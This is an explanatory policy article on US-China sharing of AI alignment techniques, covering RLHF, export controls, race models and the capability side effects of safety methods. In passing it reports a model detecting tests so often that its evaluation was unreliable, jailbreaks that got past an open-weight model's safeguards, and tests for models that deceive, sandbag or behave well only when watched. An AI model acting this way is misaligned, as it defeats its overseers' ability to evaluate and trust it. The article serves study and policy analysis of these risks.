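# Sharing AI alignment techniques between the United States and China: export controls, national security and proposals for cooperation

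## What would it mean for the United States and China to share alignment techniques?

AI alignment is research on how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. An alignment technique is a method for doing this or for checking whether a system pursues those goals. Other AI safety methods include tests for dangerous capabilities, monitoring of systems in use and procedures for handling incidents.

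The United States and China lead the world in frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A badly aligned model from either country could do harm in the other, so each government has some reason to want its rival's engineers to use good alignment methods. Each also fears giving the other an advantage or revealing its secrets. Whether sharing is acceptable therefore depends largely on what form it takes. Few people would judge publishing a paper online the same way as letting a rival's engineers test an unreleased model.

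### An example: training on human preferences

The best-known alignment technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A language model first learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text, but this alone does not make it a good assistant. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a large Meta model, Llama 3.1 405B, after only this first stage. When given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model supplies George W. Bush and then continues with unrelated text about gambling law, plant breeders' rights and the calendar for 2009.

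OpenAI published the classic remedy. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired 40 contractors and worked in three steps:

1. The contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of the time, to imitate them. This set held about 13,000 prompts.
2. The contractors ranked several of the model's own answers to the same prompt, over some 33,000 prompts. The researchers then trained a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer a person would prefer.
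3. The language model answered another 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored each answer, and an algorithm adjusted the language model towards answers that scored well.

The reward model uses people's rankings to learn to give each answer a score, s. Training adjusts the scores so that the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B fits the formula 1 / (1 + e^(s(B) − s(A))). Under this formula, people prefer each of two answers with equal scores half the time, and they prefer an answer that scores two points higher about 88% of the time.

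The contractors preferred the trained model's answers to those of plain GPT-3 85% of the time. They also preferred the answers of a trained model less than a hundredth of GPT-3's size to those of plain GPT-3. On tasks where the answer should stick to a supplied text, the share of answers containing invented information fell from 41% to 21%. Two tests of social bias showed no significant improvement.

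Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they had aligned their model to the stated preferences of their own contractors and researchers, not to any broader set of "human values". The method can therefore be shared without those preferences, which matters because the two countries have very different politics. A laboratory in Beijing could follow the same three steps with its own raters and get a model that behaves differently.

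RLHF is now one part of post-training, the stages of training that follow next-word prediction. It also makes models more useful. Lambert describes a small gain in capability from preference training and credits RLHF with enabling the success of ChatGPT. Such a side effect is called a capability externality, and it is one reason why sharing a safety method is not necessarily harmless.

The technique is also not a finished solution. Users still find jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its restrictions. Alignment has also become harder to check, because some models can detect when they are being tested. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes an examination of Anthropic's Claude 4.6 by the testing organisation Apollo Research. The model's output mentioned being in a test so often that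 Apollo concluded its results could not offer reliable evidence of alignment. At present, the two countries have partial methods and open problems to share.

### How a failure in one country reaches another

Alignment researchers worry most about loss of control, such as an AI system copying itself to new computers or improving itself without human approval. Nothing would confine such a system to the country that built it. The evidence for this risk is thin, though. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), there is now robust evidence for some harms, such as AI-assisted hacking, while the case for risks from future capabilities rests on modelling, laboratory studies and theory. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), written by a largely Chinese group, takes a similar view. It lists loss of control as a catastrophic risk whose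 consequences could be far-reaching and whose triggers are poorly understood.

A model released in one country can already be used for attacks in another. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, people in every country can download the model, run it and retrain it, and the developer cannot recall it. In August 2026 the Chinese company Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, released the weights of GLM-5.3, a model that can build complete cyberattacks on its own. In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that simple tricks got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, which sells competing models, and they acknowledge that defenders can use GLM-5.3 too. Strictly, such attacks are misuse, since a person chooses to carry them out. But teaching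 a model to refuse these requests is a task for alignment techniques, and the victims could be anywhere, including China.

Casper and colleagues add a milder risk, that a few notorious accidents in one place can put the public off a technology everywhere. They compare AI developers to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but work together on aviation safety.

### The forms that sharing can take

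A safety method can pass to a rival in at least six ways. They run here roughly from the least revealing to the most.

1. A published paper. It contains what its authors chose to put in, and it reaches everybody. The OpenAI paper of 2022 gave the number of contractors, the sizes of the datasets and the name of the algorithm, which was enough for others to repeat the work. Papers travel in both directions: the standard training recipes in Lambert's textbook include one from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

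2. Released code. This saves the recipient the labour of turning a description into a working program, and it may expose engineering details that a paper leaves out. Britain's AI Safety Institute, for instance, released Inspect, a toolkit for testing models.

3. A test set, meaning a collection of tasks with a way of scoring the answers. It shows what its makers worry about. A team that wants a dangerous capability can also use the score to measure its own progress.

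4. Advice between engineers. Some of what a good team knows is tacit knowledge, which passes between people who work together and which nobody can fully write down. Lambert says that large companies often keep cutting-edge methods to themselves, and that no book could give an exact recipe for a specific need. Advice fills that gap, but it is hard to keep within bounds. An engineer who explains why a training run failed has to describe the run.

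5. Access to a model. At the shallow end the outsider sends questions through an ordinary paid interface. At the deep end the outsider holds the weights, and can study the model's inner workings or train its safeguards away. Even shallow access permits distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another.

6. Joint testing, in which staff from both sides examine a model together. The US and British AI safety institutes did this in 2024 with OpenAI's o1, before the company deployed it. Each partner may need privileged access to the model and to the other's testing systems, and a partner with bad intentions could tamper with either.

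The subject of the work can change this order. For example, sharing a test set about biological weapons may well reveal more than sharing access to a chatbot that anyone can already buy.

Political statements tend to call all of this "cooperation". Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, distinguish coordination from collaboration. Coordination means that parties acknowledge shared views, or agree on common goals and then pursue them independently and in parallel. Collaboration means that they pursue shared goals jointly. Their example of coordination is the 2024 Seoul Ministerial Statement, in which 27 countries and the European Union affirmed common aims for AI without undertaking any joint work. The US-British testing exercise was collaboration. Bucknall and colleagues note that scholars do not agree on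 these terms, but the distinction is useful for rivals. Suppose Washington and Beijing agreed that every developer should test for self-copying before releasing a model, and each then ran its own tests at home. That would be coordination and, unlike joint testing, would not require any laboratory to let foreigners in.

One-way transfer does not fit neatly under either definition. A US laboratory that publishes a method gives it to Chinese engineers without any agreement or joint work with China. Bucknall and colleagues still count unilateral sharing by a leading country as a form of cooperation, provided that country also benefits.

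### Who holds the knowledge

Companies hold most of the practical know-how because they train the frontier models. The main US companies are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which sell access to their best models and keep the weights private. The leading Chinese developers more often publish their weights. In the Harvard lecture *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026) names Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu among the makers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. ByteDance, Baidu and Huawei employ people who contribute to international safety reports.

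Universities hold much of the rest. Berkeley and Oxford have well-known safety researchers, as do Tsinghua, Peking and Fudan universities in China. Universities and companies can be closely linked. For example, researchers from Tsinghua founded the AI company Zhipu in 2019, according to the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

Government institutes know more about testing models than about building them. The Commerce Department's CAISI tests both American and Chinese models. China has no single counterpart. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry, does some of this work, and so does the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance.

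Chinese developers trail their US rivals by months. Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that on 3 December the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The gap is larger in cybersecurity. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an October 2026 note from the research group Epoch AI, Barry placed GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models.

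Both figures compare publicly available models, and laboratories may have stronger ones in private. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, warn that some of the cybersecurity scores rest on only a few tests. Results also depend on which benchmarks are used. In April, CAISI used its own set and put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. On any of these measures, Chinese laboratories are now working with models about as capable as those that US laboratories were trying to align earlier this year or in late 2025.

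### Export controls, and a change of vocabulary

An export control requires a person or company to get a government licence before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge to certain countries or people. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls on dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. Its rules, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), include a list of controlled items, such as encryption software. The best-known controls in AI restrict China's access to advanced chips, with the stated purpose of protecting a US lead. China also has export controls.

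Under US law, an export can take place within the United States. An engineer in California who explains controlled technology to a Chinese colleague may have made a "deemed export", which the law treats as an export to the colleague's home country. Giving advice can therefore raise a licensing question.

In September 2026, President Trump signed an executive order making "super intelligence", or SI, the federal government's preferred term for AI (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). Elsewhere the term usually means a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, and some agencies were still writing "AI" in December (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). The White House had already used the new term a few days before the order, when it announced talks with China on advanced AI (Berkowitz,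 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Washington calls these talks the SI Dialogue, while Beijing calls them the AI Dialogue.

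## Why might a state help its rival make AI safer, and why might it refuse?

A state can have selfish reasons both to help a rival make AI safer and to refuse. Bucknall and colleagues note that rivals cooperate on strategic technology partly because no state can manage cross-border risks alone. But help could also make the rival stronger or bolder.

### A worked example

Suppose a rival's AI has a 10% chance of causing a disaster that would do 100 units of harm to the home country. The home country has an alignment technique that would halve that chance, so sharing it would reduce the expected harm from 10 units to 5. But the technique would also make the rival's AI more useful, and the rival's added strength would do the home country 3 units of harm. Sharing would still leave the home country better off by 2 units.

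Then the rival's leaders notice that each deployment is safer, and they deploy twice as much. Two 5% chances of disaster have replaced one 10% chance, so the expected loss is back at about 10. The rival is still stronger, so sharing now produces a net loss of 3. This is risk compensation, which means taking more risk because a safety measure has made each risky act less dangerous.

In general, sharing pays if

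p × L × (1 − (1 − r) × g) > C

Here p is the chance of a disaster without the technique, and L is the home country's loss if it happens. The technique removes a fraction r of the risk in each deployment, the rival's deployment then grows by a factor g, and C is the cost of the rival's added strength. (The formula simply adds up small chances, which is close enough: two 5% chances really make 9.75%.)

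With the numbers above, sharing benefits the home country as long as g is below 1.4, meaning that the rival's deployment grows by less than 40%. If a better technique removed 90% of the risk, the rival's deployment could grow almost sevenfold before sharing left the home country worse off.

### The missing numbers

Nobody knows any of these five quantities for an AI catastrophe. Researchers can measure r for everyday failures, as OpenAI did when it tested how RLHF affected the rate of invented information, but not for catastrophic ones, because there is no record of catastrophes to compare.

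Figures for p are guesses. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models a race between AI companies. Gan takes a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and also tries 25%. Gan says such numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates.

The loss L depends on the kind of accident. A Chinese chatbot that gives its users bad medical advice does almost no harm to the United States, but a Chinese system that copied itself across the internet could harm Americans as much as an American system that did the same.

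C depends on how much a lead in AI is worth. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that the winner of a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI) would necessarily gain a decisive advantage. A government that restricts chip exports to protect its lead presumably values that lead highly.

Finally, g depends on decisions in the rival's ministries and companies, and most of the disagreement about sharing comes down to it.

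### Seatbelts and brakes

The worry about g has a well-known statement in RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a commentary from the US research organisation. It warns that sharing the "seatbelts and brakes" of AI could help Chinese organisations "drive faster and more dangerously". People give more important jobs to systems that they trust, in civilian life and in the armed forces. RAND sees three ways in which this could hurt the United States:

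- China could become a more formidable competitor.
- China's military could adopt AI that is slightly safer but still unreliable, and a malfunction could spark a crisis.
- Wider use could set the scene for a catastrophic accident that spills over China's borders.

US officials once reasoned similarly about Pakistan. They feared that it would keep its nuclear weapons at higher readiness if the United States shared locks for them.

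In the formula, C covers a more formidable competitor, while g covers the military crisis and the spreading accident. For g, it matters how much more the rival deploys in response. If a technique halves the risk of each deployment, the total danger rises only if the rival more than doubles its deployment. RAND doesn't estimate how much more China would deploy, so the argument shows that the total danger could rise, but not that it probably would.

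RAND prefers that Washington talk to Chinese experts about topics such as risk management and incident reporting, which give away fewer technical insights, though it concedes that some of these could have the same seatbelt effect. The United States might also learn from these talks. When RAND published the commentary, all three of China's regulations on AI systems required some form of incident reporting, while Americans were still discussing how to do it.

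### Why rivals cut corners

Formal models of technology races are used to predict how rivals would behave given their incentives. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) is an early and influential example. In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works as intended with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

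A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 1, a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice. If nobody knows how capable any team is, each of n teams chooses a safety level of μ / (e × n), or full safety if that exceeds 1.

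For two teams and μ = 1, the formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 56% |
| Everybody's capability | 67% | 42% |

Lower enmity makes every case in the table safer, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest sharing technologies or discoveries as one way to lower it. In their model, sharing a safety method could help only by lowering enmity, because a given amount of safety always slows development by the same amount, whatever the method. However, the risk for two bitter rivals who know nothing about anyone's capabilities rises from 50% to 67% if they learn about them.

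This matters because some forms of sharing, such as joint testing, show each side how capable the other is. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, reworked the model to find when such knowledge is dangerous. In the 2013 version, the competitor with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck, and call a race decisive when a small lead makes victory very likely. They find that it is safer for rivals to know each other's capabilities than to keep them secret, unless the race is highly decisive. A state that learns it is far behind has less reason to take risks, but one that learns it is level with its rival may drop its precautions to get ahead.

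Cold War history suggests that a race can intensify both when a state learns of its rival's progress and when that progress is kept secret. When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, Americans learned that they were slightly behind in space and hurried to catch up. In the missile race, the harm came from secrecy. Khrushchev boasted of missiles that he did not have, and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union had a large lead. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four.

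Knowing the true gap between their AI developers could calm or alarm Washington and Beijing, depending on how decisive they think the race is. Nobody has a good way to measure that belief.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser, as well as the winner, can cause a disaster. Each state then benefits less from its own caution, so both take less care and the risk rises. This supports the argument based on accidents that cross borders, since if both countries' systems can go wrong, neither will spend enough on safety when left to itself. A free alignment technique might make up part of the shortfall, though their model does not include such gifts.

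### When a safer technology makes a race riskier

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, ask what happens when the technology itself becomes safer. In their model, two states race for a decisive military or political advantage. Each has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3 and may move up a level by chance each period. It can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version it understands better, or wait. The powerful version is more likely both to win the race and to cause a disaster that harms both states. At level 3, a state has mastered the technology and cannot cause a disaster. Both states would rather lose the race than suffer the disaster.

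In one example enmity is fairly low, at 0.3, and one state is a level ahead. The outcome depends on how likely the most powerful version is to cause a disaster each time a state deploys it:

- Above about 20%, both states wait. If the laggard draws level, they deploy only the weaker version.
- Between about 17% and 20%, the laggard still waits and the leader deploys the weaker version. If they draw level, both deploy the powerful one.
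- Below about 17%, both always deploy the most powerful version they have.

A safety advance that cut the risk from 21% to 16% would therefore make the race as a whole more dangerous, even though each deployment would be safer. Once both states are deploying everything they have, further safety improvements reduce the overall danger.

A safety advance is more likely to lower the total risk when the rivals are bitter enemies, because they are already willing to deploy dangerous systems and have less room to take more risks. By this logic, it is better to share a safety method with an enemy than with a mild competitor. Enmity itself never makes a race safer in the model by Stafford and colleagues.

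They also find that strengthening a rival is not always harmful. A capable but desperate laggard may gamble on a system it barely understands, and it might take more care if it caught up. They warn against treating this as a general reason to close gaps between great powers, and think that building trust may work better. They suggest that researchers would sometimes be wiser to hold back small safety advances until these add up to a large reduction in risk. The worked example supports this, since a technique that removes 90% of the risk can offset a much larger increase in a rival's boldness than one that removes half.

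The model fits one-way sharing only loosely, because in the model a safety advance lowers the risk for both states at once. When a leader shares a method it already uses, only the recipient's systems become safer, so the leader has no new reason to take more risks.

### Knowledge in exchange for restraint

A state could also offer its rival help in exchange for a promise to stop AI research. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) is named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps states with civilian nuclear technology after they promise not to build nuclear weapons. In the paper's model, two states do research that may lead to "transformative AI", a breakthrough that is an unknown distance away. Along the way, each makes useful discoveries and sometimes causes failures that hurt both. The leader offers to hand over an older discovery whenever it makes a new one,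 provided the laggard does no research of its own. If either side cheats, the race resumes.

If the leader shares its knowledge and the laggard stops racing in return, the leader can be sure of reaching the breakthrough first. The laggard gets a stream of tested knowledge without funding the research, and there are fewer failures because only one side is experimenting. Payments would not always work in place of knowledge, because a laggard that accepts them falls further behind until it can no longer credibly threaten to resume racing, and the leader can then stop paying. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to resume racing if the leader breaks the deal.

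When the stakes are high and ordinary AI advances are fairly valuable, the deal works only if the gap between the leader and the laggard is neither too small nor too large. In one numerical example, a laggard one discovery behind prefers to race and a leader three or more ahead prefers not to share, so they can agree only when the gap is two. Agreement is sometimes possible even if one side cannot see whether the other is cheating.

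The United States and China seem unlikely to make this bargain over alignment techniques. The laggard has to give up the main prize, but China has declared that it wants to lead the world in AI by 2030. The leader has to be able to withhold knowledge from the laggard, which it cannot do if it publishes its alignment research. The nuclear precedent is also disputed. Stafford and Trager cite studies in which states that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek weapons, although one of these studies also found that joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty made a weapons programme less likely.

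### Why the models disagree

*Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that sharing can backfire, while *The IAEA Solution* finds that it can end a race. The results differ mainly because the papers make different assumptions about what the recipient may do next. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a state is free to deploy more when its technology becomes safer, so g can rise. In *The IAEA Solution*, the recipient has agreed to stop its research. *The IAEA Solution* also assumes that shared knowledge carries no risk of failure, because the leader has already tested it. Its result therefore applies to sharing with conditions. A US laboratory that posts an alignment paper online sets no conditions, so *Safety Not Guaranteed* is the better guide to most present-day sharing.

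In Gan's model of competing companies, sharing could end a race in another way. If every company immediately published its findings about capabilities, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace they would have chosen together. The cost C would disappear because no company would have a lead to lose. Gan adds that real publication is late and incomplete, and that the findings would also reach foreign rivals. States that shared their findings this way would give up the advantage that export controls are meant to protect.

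All these models assume that the players know how dangerous each choice is, but real governments do not. Some alignment techniques find hidden faults, and a developer who learns that a system is worse than expected has a reason to deploy it less. Risk compensation is therefore a stronger objection to sharing methods that make systems behave better than to sharing tests that detect misbehavior. But a test that passed a dangerous system would encourage the recklessness that RAND fears, and some AI models can now recognize when they are being tested.

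### Does danger hold racers back?

Making AI safer can embolden a rival only if fear of disaster was holding it back. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a model in which it does not. A catastrophe in this model hits all players, whoever causes it, so the risk does not affect each player's choice between moving first and letting another do so. They race as if the danger did not exist, and sharing a safety method would therefore not make them race faster. Gan summarises a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh with the opposite result. Two firms race for ever if the risk is low, but a high risk rules out such a race. In that case, sharing a safety method could keep the race going by lowering the risk.

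*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) provides a little experimental evidence. In the experiment, 338 people played a race game in pairs, choosing safe or unsafe development in each round. Safe development moved a player one step forward. Unsafe development moved them one and a half steps and paid more, but raised their chance of a setback at the end. The maximum chance of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

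Players chose the unsafe option about as often at 60% as at 90%. The best predictor of a player's choice was the opponent's last move, since people tended to answer unsafe play with unsafe play. Players who fell behind also took more risks, though this effect was statistically weaker. If governments behaved like this, a moderate change in risk would hardly affect g. But the players were not governments, and the setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk. The findings about opponents and falling behind also come from exploratory analyses, done after the planned comparisons had found nothing.

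The conduct of militaries and companies suggests that the answer depends on how the AI is used. Stafford and colleagues wrote in 2022 that major military powers had refrained from deploying fully autonomous robotic weapons for fear of horrific mistakes. A modest gain in reliability could change that decision, so RAND's warning is most convincing for military uses. Commercial developers seem less cautious. Zhipu released the weights of GLM-5.3 despite the model's weak safeguards, so better safeguards would probably not have made the company much bolder. They might not have made the model much safer either, because users can train them away. Both g and r in the formula would therefore be low.

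Even a generous supply of safety methods may reduce the risk of catastrophe less than slowing research would. In Gan's main scenario, three racing companies spend 5% of their computing power on safety, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. Requiring all three to spend 25% would lower it to 54%, while an agreement on a common pace of research would lower it to 4%. The inputs are invented and the scenario concerns companies, not states, so only the contrast between these results is of interest. Still, it suggests that a government should not treat sharing as a substitute for limits on the race.

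### If the rival would find the method anyway

RAND is cautious about sharing techniques even though withholding them may only delay China, whose AI researchers are highly skilled and will probably discover most of them eventually. It argues that a lead of even a few months could be important, especially if AI progress becomes much faster.

If Chinese engineers are six months from finding a technique, sharing it today makes their systems safer six months sooner but also strengthens China six months sooner. A shorter lead reduces both the gain and the harm from sharing, so whichever was larger probably remains larger. Faster progress makes a lead more valuable, but it may also make a badly aligned system more dangerous. For the main scenario, Gan simply assumes that three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months of an 18-month period of accelerating progress. If that is roughly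 right, a government that held back an alignment technique to protect a short lead could leave its rival without it when the danger is greatest.

RAND argues that experts who already know each other can cooperate faster when a danger becomes urgent, and that a lack of earlier contact was an obstacle when the United States considered sharing locks for nuclear weapons with China and Pakistan. This is a reason for American and Chinese specialists to keep talking, even about techniques that neither government is ready to share.

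## Which safety methods would also give away capability or secrets?

How much a state loses by sharing (C in the formula above) depends on the method. An agreed definition of "AI incident" gives away almost nothing, while a test that shows how to get hacking skills out of a model may give away a lot.

### Four risks and four areas

Bucknall and colleagues list four things that could go wrong when rivals work together on AI safety:

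1. The work advances the global frontier. Dangerous capabilities become available to everybody, including states that would have preferred to be alone in having them.
2. The work helps the rival more than it helps the home country. This matters most to the side that is ahead.
3. The work exposes secrets about something other than AI. Researchers who want to estimate what AI hackers could do to a country's networks, for instance, need detailed knowledge of those networks.
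4. The work gives a hostile partner an opening for sabotage, such as hiding a backdoor in jointly written software.

They then judge four areas of research against these risks. Verification research looks for ways to confirm claims about an AI system, such as how much computing power went into training it. Protocols are agreed procedures and standards. Infrastructure means the software and computing power that safety researchers use. Evaluations test what models can do and how they behave.

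| Area | Advances the global frontier | Helps the rival more | Exposes other secrets | Allows sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification research | Minimal: it confirms claims about a system and does not improve the system | Minimal: the parties can stick to properties that they all know about | Minimal to moderate: work on checks built into chips may reveal details of the hardware | Minimal to moderate: a partner could build in a way to fake compliance |
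| Protocols | Minimal: they write down what people already know | Minimal: the parties can stick to shared knowledge | Minimal: the parties can leave out national security topics | Minimal: nobody handles an AI system, though states have used standards to favour their own interests |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate: general-purpose tools also help ordinary AI research | Minimal to moderate: the rival could use the tools for its own ends, though its partners might notice | Moderate: each side may have to describe its existing systems | Moderate: a partner could divert computing power or tamper with shared tools |
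| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate: some tests include ways of drawing out a model's abilities | Minimal to moderate: the rival learns those ways | Moderate: tests on weapons or hacking need specialist knowledge | Minimal to moderate: sharing test questions is fairly safe, but joint testing gives access to models |

Bucknall and colleagues conclude that verification and protocols are the most suitable areas for cooperation between rivals, but they don't rule out the other two. Their ratings are expert judgements based on the nature of the work and on precedents such as the Open Skies Treaty, which let states fly over each other's territory with sensors of an agreed resolution. The researchers did not measure how much any past project had leaked or how far it had helped a rival.

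Each rating also covers very different activities. Britain's testing toolkit Inspect and a jointly owned supercomputer both count as infrastructure, but only the supercomputer could be used to train a weapon. Similarly, a test of hacking skill might expose state secrets, but a test for biased answers does not. The table also barely covers alignment techniques, which Bucknall and colleagues mention mainly in passing, with RLHF as their example of a safety method that also improves performance. Each technique can be assessed against the same four risks, though the results are again a matter of judgement.

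### Training on human preferences

*Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024), a brief for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, covers what unofficial US-China talks can safely discuss. Guest and Williams warn that sharing techniques such as RLHF with a rival would also help the rival build more useful systems, including offensive ones.

Any harm from disclosing the basic method of reinforcement learning from human feedback has already happened. The method has been public since 2017, and OpenAI's 2022 paper applied it to following instructions. A US company could still give away the expensive parts: its raters' rankings, the instructions they worked from and the reward model trained on those rankings. A rival with a good reward model could skip most of the human labour. The data might also reveal what customers ask for and which requests the company considers dangerous. Either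 partner could also sabotage the other by supplying some rankings that teach a model bad behaviour.

### Written principles

In constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, a model ranks responses in place of human raters, following a written list of principles. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) cites results in which models trained with this kind of AI feedback were less harmful than models trained with RLHF alone, did better on some reasoning tasks and invented fewer facts.

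A Chinese company has already used an American alignment method in a competing product. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes how DeepSeek used constitutional AI, which Anthropic had published two years earlier, for questions whose answers no program can check. The model voted on its own answers, and the votes served as feedback. DeepSeek credits this with significantly better results in subjective evaluations and calls the general approach "of paramount importance".

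The principles themselves are much less sensitive. They describe the behaviour that a company wants, which its customers can mostly observe anyway.

### Interpretability

Interpretability research studies a model's inner workings to find out how it arrives at its answers. That understanding can also help developers build better models. Guest and Williams cautiously give one example, in which interpretability work done for safety reasons seems to have contributed to methods that let models handle longer texts.

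Some of these tools can also change a model. In representation engineering, a researcher changes the model's behaviour by altering the internal patterns that correspond to a concept or tendency. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) note in *Misalignment or misuse?* that this requires access to the model's internal activity, which normally only its developer has. Anyone can get this access to an open-weight model.

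The main secrets that could leak are those of the model being studied. An American team that published a detailed analysis of an unreleased model could reveal how its company builds models. The two sides could avoid this by studying models whose weights are already public, including the many released by leading Chinese developers.

### Monitoring a model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. A person or another model can monitor this text for signs that the model is planning something its users would not want. Bucknall and colleagues think that cooperating to evaluate such monitoring systems avoids the risks of testing the models directly.

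The reasoning text, however, is excellent training material. DeepSeek trained one version of its V2.5 model on short chains of reasoning and another on data from its reasoning model, R1. The version trained on R1 data scored 83.2% on a mathematics test, compared with 74.6% for the other version, and 37.4% on a programming test, compared with 31.1%. Its answers to the mathematics questions were also about twice as long. A laboratory that gave a rival thousands of transcripts to show how its monitor works would also give the rival data to improve its own models in this way. It would do better to share the monitor's design with a few invented examples.

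### Tests for deception

Some safety tests check whether a model misleads its users, hides its abilities or behaves well only when someone is watching. Sharing them would help a rival learn whether it can trust its own systems. Guest and Williams suggest sharing technical details of tests for abilities that could help a misaligned system evade oversight. Scores on these tests could in principle guide someone trying to build such a system, but few developers want a model that evades their own oversight.

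Sharing test questions can harm the side that shares them. Questions that circulate widely can end up in training data, which inflates scores, so models might pass without having become more honest. The two sides would limit the damage if they shared the method for writing new questions but kept their own sets private.

Guest and Williams list three other kinds of research that add little to AI capabilities: detecting unusual behaviour, training systems not to seek power, and keeping several AI systems safe when they interact. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung would add robustness, which makes a model behave consistently when someone tries to trick it. Robustness helps a model stick to whatever goals it already has, but does not give it new ones.

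### Why tests for weapons and hacking are different

A test for dangerous abilities has to measure the most a model can do, because a criminal may succeed with a better prompt where a tester failed. Testers therefore develop elicitation techniques, which draw out a model's best performance and can also be valuable outside testing. Bucknall and colleagues cite the instruction to "think step by step", which improved results on many tasks and which some developers now build into their reasoning models. A team that shares its best techniques for testing hacking skill may also help others use a model to hack.

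The test questions are sensitive too. A good test of whether a model could help make a biological weapon draws on expert knowledge of how to make one, and the answer key contains the correct answers.

Experts disagree about how much to share. In a Brookings Institution commentary, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) want officials and technical experts to exchange alignment and control techniques, as well as protocols for testing AI capabilities in hacking and in biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. Guest and Williams are more cautious: they would discuss the rules for running dangerous-capability tests, but recommend sharing technical details only for tests about evading oversight.

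MacCarthy and Schonander do not specify what a "protocol" would contain, and the risk of sharing one depends largely on that. Two governments could agree that developers must test whether a model helps users work with pathogens before every release, and how bad a result should stop the release, without exchanging any test questions. It would be harder to help a laboratory that wants to run the test but does not know how to do it well, because a vague protocol would be of little use and a detailed one would carry the risks above.

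### Measuring the side effects

The best-known attempt to replace such judgements with numbers is now more than two years old. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, suspected that many supposed advances in safety were really advances in general ability under another name. They tested this in three steps:

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen ordinary benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense.
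2. They used a statistical method, principal component analysis, to find the single scale on which the models differed most. It accounted for about 71% of the variation, and each model's position on it became its capability score.
3. They ranked the models by capability and by their scores on each safety benchmark, and calculated how well the two rankings matched.

A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and a negative correlation means more capable models tend to be less safe. Ren and colleagues called anything below 40% low. For comparison, they cite a correlation of 81.5% between mathematics scores on the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance tests that measure much the same thing.

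| What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Knows everyday moral rules (ETHICS) | 82% |
| Avoids common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 81% |
| Gives good answers in conversation (MT-Bench) | 79% |
| Wins users' votes against other models (Chatbot Arena) | 62% |
| Resists jailbreaks (three kinds of attack) | −28% to −43% |
| Does not simply repeat the user's opinion (sycophancy) | −67% |
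| Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks largely tracked models' capability, including the two benchmarks that measured human preferences, the target of RLHF. More capable models scored higher on tests of knowing what is right, but often not on tests of behaving well.

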